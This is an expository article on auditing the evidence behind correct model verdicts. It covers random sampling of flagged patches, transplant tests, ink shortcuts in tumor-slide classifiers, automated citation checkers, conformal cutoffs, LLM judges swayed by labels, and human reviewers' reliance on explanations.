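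Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) later found a sharper limit for learners that collect their own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, they construct a problem with only two steps and a reward that depends on d parameters. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with feedback on each step, but exponentially in d with feedback only on the outcome.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that outcome labels contain information about a step's validity only if valid and invalid steps lead to different outcomes. When a slip like 0.95300 for 0.95263 leaves the final answer correct, more outcome labels can't reveal it.

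## How to audit cited evidence

When reviewers can't detect a faulty step from the final answer, they have to examine the steps themselves, and the same is true of patches and passages. This takes expert time. Checking verdicts usually takes less, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone needs to audit the evidence at all.

### When accurate verdicts are enough

Accurate verdicts are enough if the data stay the same and nobody uses the evidence. Suppose a laboratory puts ink on its tumor slides, and a program that reacts to ink sorts the slides into an urgent and a routine pile. The piles will be right as long as the laboratory inks all its tumor slides and no others. If nobody looks at the patches the program flags, it doesn't matter that some show ink on healthy tissue.

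Even a change in the data doesn't always require an audit of the evidence. A laboratory that buys a new scanner can measure verdict accuracy again on a few hundred labeled slides, which may well cost less than having pathologists examine patches. But this works only if the true labels arrive soon enough to act on and the sample includes the unusual cases. If one tumor slide in 1,000 lacks ink, a sample of 300 tumor slides will include none without ink about 74 percent of the time. The measured accuracy would then stay perfect, although the program misses every tumor without ink.

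Accurate verdicts are not enough when people learn from the evidence or act on it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some had no help, some received an AI's advice alone, and others received the advice with a correct or an incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations for correct advice made people perform worse, both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they classified buildings by themselves.

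### Checking a random sample of flagged parts

The most direct audit is to draw correct verdicts at random, take one flagged part from each, and have an expert label it. If a share e of the flagged parts is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest e that still gives this outcome a 5 percent chance is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who makes 300 checks and finds no errors can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.99 percent of such parts are wrong. The table gives the upper limits for other results.

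| Errors found | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The checks have to be independent, so each flagged patch should come from a different slide. An auditor could also make 300 checks by taking thirty flagged patches from each of ten slides. But if the patches on a slide are either all right or all wrong, those checks cover only ten independent cases, and the limit is 26 percent. If the developers change the program after seeing the errors, the next audit needs new slides.

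Passing the audit puts an upper limit on how often the flagged parts have the wrong label. It doesn't show that the model used those parts, or that it flagged every part it should have. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches, 50 of which contain tumor, and the model flags ten of the 50 and nothing else. The model passes because every flagged patch contains tumor, even though it missed 80 percent of the tumor patches.

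Sampling the unflagged patches is a poor remedy because so few of them contain tumor. In this example only 40 of 9,990 do, and a random sample of 300 would include none of those 40 about 30 percent of the time. If the sample contained no tumor, the upper confidence limit would still be 1 percent, or about 100 missed patches, which is twice the number of tumor patches on the slide. It is better to have experts label every part of a smaller number of bags, for example by outlining all the tumor on 30 slides or reading every retrieved passage for 50 questions.

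### Showing a part alone or in a negative bag

An auditor can test whether a flagged part is enough for the model's verdict by giving the model that part alone, relying on the identity f(x) = F({x}), or by transplanting it into a negative bag. On slides, a transplant means replacing one patch of a benign slide with the flagged patch and running the program again. The table shows what five imaginary programs would output after each has correctly given a verdict of "tumor" and flagged a patch.

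| What the program reacts to | Flagged patch alone | Healthy patch alone | Flagged patch in a benign slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor in the flagged patch | Tumor | No tumor | Tumor |
| Ink in the flagged patch | Tumor | No tumor | Tumor |
| Ink elsewhere on the slide | No tumor | No tumor | No tumor |
| The absence of the stamp found on benign slides | Tumor | Tumor | No tumor |
| A high average over all patches | Tumor | No tumor | No tumor |

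The program that reacts to tumor in the flagged patch and the one that reacts to ink there give identical answers. Passing both tests therefore shows only that the patch is enough for the program to reach its verdict, not that the program recognizes tumor. The fourth program would pass a test that used only the flagged patch, but it fails the test with the healthy patch because it gives that patch the same verdict.

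A failed test is harder to interpret, because the program may still have used the flagged part. The fifth program did use the flagged patch, but one patch among 10,000 barely changes the average. Transplanting all the tumor patches together would change its verdict. Similarly, a part that is evidence only when combined with another, such as one of two birth dates, has to be transplanted with the other part.

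Critics can object that the model has never seen such inputs in training, so its answers may mean little. This is a serious problem when the model is given single parts. MISMO, for example, mislabeled most newsgroup posts it received one at a time. A transplant keeps the bag at its normal size, but the new patch may differ from its surroundings in stain or sharpness, and the model may react to the mismatch.

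Transplanting a flagged patch from a tumor slide into a benign slide can change the verdict simply because the patch doesn't match its new slide. Auditors can measure this effect by also transplanting healthy patches from the same tumor slides. If flagged patches change 90 percent of the verdicts and healthy ones change 2 percent, the mismatch can't explain the result. If both change 40 percent, the test doesn't show that the flagged patches matter more than healthy ones. Using benign slides from the same laboratory and scanner reduces the mismatch. Even a clear result doesn't prove that the flagged patch decided the original verdict, because another patch on the tumor slide may also have been enough.

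With a language model, the auditor can put the cited passage among unrelated ones and ask the question again. The model may be able to answer without the cited passage, so the auditor also has to ask the question with only the unrelated passages. If the model still answers correctly, the first test provides no evidence about the citation. Changing the fact in the cited passage, as Abbas and colleagues did with years, avoids this problem unless the model detects the change.

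### Separating the evidence from its usual companions

A test can show whether a program recognizes tumor or ink only if it includes images that have one without the other. Ordinary test sets often contain only images with both or neither.

| | Ink | No ink |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor | Common | Does the program still find the tumor? |
| No tumor | Does the program raise a false alarm? | Common |

An audit needs benign slides with ink to test whether the program mistakes ink for a sign of malignancy. If the program raises no false alarm on 300 independent benign slides with ink, we can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate on such slides is at most about 1 percent.

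An auditor first needs a list of candidate companions to test, which bag labels can supply. Software can group similar patches and calculate how often each group's patches come from positive slides. A pathologist can then look at a few examples from the groups that occur almost only on positive slides and pick out the decoys. Groups that occur almost only on negative slides matter too, as the marker tests showed.

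Collecting new slides is safer than editing old ones because digitally erased ink may leave traces that the network reacts to, like the gray patches in the breast MRI study. Passing the test rules out reliance only on the accompanying features that someone thought to check.

### Programs that check citations

A developer can have experts check 300 citations now and then, but not every citation from a system that writes thousands a day. Developers therefore use automated checkers, which are programs that judge whether a passage supports a claim.

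In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight attribution metrics on 1,610 claims from four data sets. People had labeled whether the cited evidence supported each claim. The table gives the AUC of four metrics. Word overlap counts shared words, and BERTScore compares words by meaning. The entailment model judges whether one text follows from another, and MiniCheck was built to check claims against documents.

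| Data set | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The entailment model is the best of the eight on AttributedQA and almost useless on LFQA. LFQA's long answers can't be the whole reason, because the same model is also the best on HAGRID, which also has long answers but much shorter evidence.

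A checker's good results on some sets are also a poor guide to how well it will do on another. The checker with the best average on three of the four sets had an AUC on the remaining set that was, on average, 0.172 below that of the best checker for that set. Using MiniCheck on every set reduced the average gap to 0.044, but nobody could have known this before testing all four.

Large language models were steadier judges. Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets, but it cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 15 percent of the items. Agreement between two such models is only weak evidence that they are right. On 160 items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.83 with each other (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only about 0.47 with the human labels.

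The measured rate of unsupported citations also depends on the checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written summaries of scientific literature and got rates from about 3 to about 18 percent. Three of the checkers largely agreed on which citations were supported, but of the citations that one of them flagged as unsupported, another rated 60 to 80 percent as supported.

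A checker's known error rates can't always be used to correct its results. On 208 test pairs with human labels, the strictest checker wrongly rejected 75 percent of the supported claims and correctly rejected 97 percent of the unsupported ones. At those rates, it would reject at least 75 percent of any set of citations. It rejected no more than about 18 percent of the citations in the summaries, so the error rates from the test pairs clearly don't apply there, and a correction based on them would be meaningless.

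Goo and colleagues instead limit how many unsupported citations escape an imperfect checker, using a method called *conformal prediction*:

1. Collect n citations that people have labeled unsupported, and have the checker give each a score for how well the passage supports the claim.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of misses one will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up.
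3. Flag every new citation that scores no higher than this.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99 labeled ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places among theirs, so the rule has at least a 90 percent chance of catching it. This holds even if the checker is inaccurate, but a bad checker flags more good citations, which takes up reviewers' time.

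The method worked as promised on citations like those used to set the cutoff, but those were easy cases, made by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. On claims that people had labeled unsupported in a different data set, the cutoff meant to catch 90 percent caught only 37 percent. If 10 percent of a system's citations are unsupported, a reviewer using that cutoff would miss about 6 in every 100 citations instead of 1. Setting the cutoff with harder examples restores the guarantee, but reviewers then have more flagged citations to read.

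Goo and colleagues' program also tries to repair a flagged citation by replacing it with another retrieved passage that supports the claim. This improves support, but it is post-rationalization, because the program chooses the new passage after the claim has been written.

### Judges that rationalize their scores

A language model that judges evidence usually explains its score, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached that score. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries to compare. In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. The researchers then changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program.

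In one test, the judge gave its verdict with the labels swapped, then learned the correct labels. It changed its verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases, although the texts were the same. Asking it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference.

A stricter procedure reduced the verdict changes to between 5 and 22 percent. The judge had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then score the summaries only from these notes. More frequent ties alone do not seem to explain the reduction. Without labels, this judge called 82 to 94 percent of pairs a tie, but the judges that only considered the four criteria also called 71 to 84 percent of those pairs a tie, and they still changed most of their verdicts after the labels changed. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they tested summaries, not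 citations.

A judge told that an answer is correct may find reasons to accept the cited passage as support for it. To reduce this risk, an auditor can withhold whether the answer is correct and require the judge to give an exact quotation before scoring. Mixing in claims paired with passages that are on topic but don't support them also helps, because the share of these pairs that the judge accepts directly measures its leniency.

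### Whether people notice wrong evidence

Human experts are the standard for all these checks, but they can also miss wrong evidence, especially when the verdict is right. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 students 19 logic puzzles, along with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. Thirteen of the answers were correct, but six of these came with an irrelevant explanation. In one puzzle, the correct answer was to remove the word "flowers" because the other words were names of flowers, but the explanation described those names as colors.

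Students solved significantly fewer of these six puzzles than of the seven with correct answers and good explanations. Their confidence was not significantly lower. Cabitza and colleagues infer from this that the students didn't notice the bad explanations, but that is doubtful. Anyone who accepted the chatbot's answer was right, so the extra mistakes came from students who rejected it, perhaps because the explanation looked wrong. The six puzzles may also have been harder.

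*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar result for people who classified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, particularly among non-experts. It also points out that such experiments used deliberately misleading explanations, so they don't show how smaller errors affect people.

Highlighting makes review faster but can make it less critical. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with two minutes for each. Some students saw colored highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question. The others saw the same answers without highlights.

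| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

By these figures, highlights improve reviewers' overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, highlights would raise reviewers' accuracy from 78.5 to 83.0 percent. But reviewers would also accept 45 percent of the wrong answers instead of 28 percent, and they are usually there to catch wrong answers. The results varied widely between students, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

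Citations also make people who never open them trust an answer more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random ones taken from other people's questions, though relevant links raised trust further. Participants looked at a citation for only 9.8 percent of the answers that had any.

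*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 Americans in which reference links raised trust in AI search results about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Only random links lowered trust somewhat, perhaps because people can see that a link is about an unrelated subject, whereas an invented link can still look relevant.

Reviewers seem to do better with the evidence alone than with an AI's argument about it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. They relied on the AI more and caught fewer of its errors when a language model explained the answer, and they relied on it less when shown the most relevant passages. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI assistance for people judging whether statements were factual. Showing the evidence with the search results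 was the only kind that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong.

Explanations are not always harmful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no increase in reliance on wrong advice when explanations quoted the evidence and described how it contributed to the verdict, but it warns that selective quotation may be harder to spot in longer documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI's help caught most, but not all, of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its mistakes hurt them.

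Experts should therefore label each part before seeing the verdict, and without highlights or explanations. The auditor can also measure how often experts miss errors by adding parts that are known to be wrong. If experts catch a share d of these, the calculated limit on the error rate has to be divided by d. For example, if they catch only 55 percent, 300 checks that find no errors give a limit of 1.8 percent instead of 1 percent. The added errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or d will look too high, as happened with the cutoff for citations.

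### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 slides with tumor and 1,000 without. It gives the correct verdict on 950 of each, so its accuracy is 95 percent. On every slide it calls "tumor", it marks the patch with the highest score.

Even with this accuracy, all 950 marks on correctly classified tumor slides could be wrongly placed on ink over healthy tissue. If healthy tissue looks the same on slides with and without tumors, the 5 percent false-alarm rate implies that at most about 50 of those marks (5.3 percent) are wrong. The hospital doesn't know whether this assumption is true, so it audits the marks.

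The auditor samples 300 of the 950 slides and mixes their marked patches with 60 healthy patches that resemble tumor. Pathologists label all 360 patches without knowing the verdicts. They reject 6 of the 300 marked patches and 54 of the 60 healthy ones, so they catch about 90 percent of wrong patches. Assuming they reject no correct ones, the estimated error rate is 2 percent (6 of 300) divided by 0.9, or 2.2 percent.

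With 6 errors in 300 checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 3.9 percent. The pathologists' true detection rate could be as low as 81 percent, which raises the limit to 4.8 percent. The 3.9 and 81 percent figures each have a 5 percent chance of being too optimistic, so the hospital can be at least 90 percent confident in the 4.8 percent limit. The hospital skips the search for missed patches because it doesn't use the program to measure tumors.

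In the transplant test, the auditor puts 100 of the confirmed tumor patches into benign slides that the program had classified correctly, one patch per slide. The verdict changes to "tumor" on 88 slides. When the auditor instead inserts healthy patches from the same tumor slides, the verdict changes on 3. A marked patch is therefore usually enough to produce a "tumor" verdict, and the mismatch between the patch and its new slide explains little of the effect.

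A technician mentions that the laboratory often circles tumors in ink before scanning. To separate the effect of ink from that of tumor, the auditor collects 100 benign slides with ink and 100 tumor slides without it. The program raises false alarms on 40 percent of the benign slides, up from 5 percent, and finds 80 percent of the tumors, down from 95 percent. It has learned to react to ink as well as tumor.

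The earlier results were correct but couldn't reveal this, because many marked patches lay on the edge of a tumor and contained both tumor and ink. The pathologists were right to accept these patches, and transplanting them also transplanted the ink.

| What the hospital wants to know | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Does the marked patch contain tumor? | Yes for about 98 percent of correct "tumor" verdicts, and probably for at least 95 percent |
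| Is the marked patch enough for the program's verdict? | Usually |
| Does the program rely on tumor alone? | No |
| Will its verdicts be as accurate elsewhere? | Not where ink is used differently |

At a hospital that inked only benign slides, the program would be right on about 60 percent of the benign slides and 80 percent of the tumor slides. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy would fall from 95 to 70 percent. The first hospital can still use the marks to show pathologists where to look, as long as its slides don't change. Before anyone installs the program elsewhere, the developers should retrain it with inked benign slides, and the auditor should repeat the tests on new slides.
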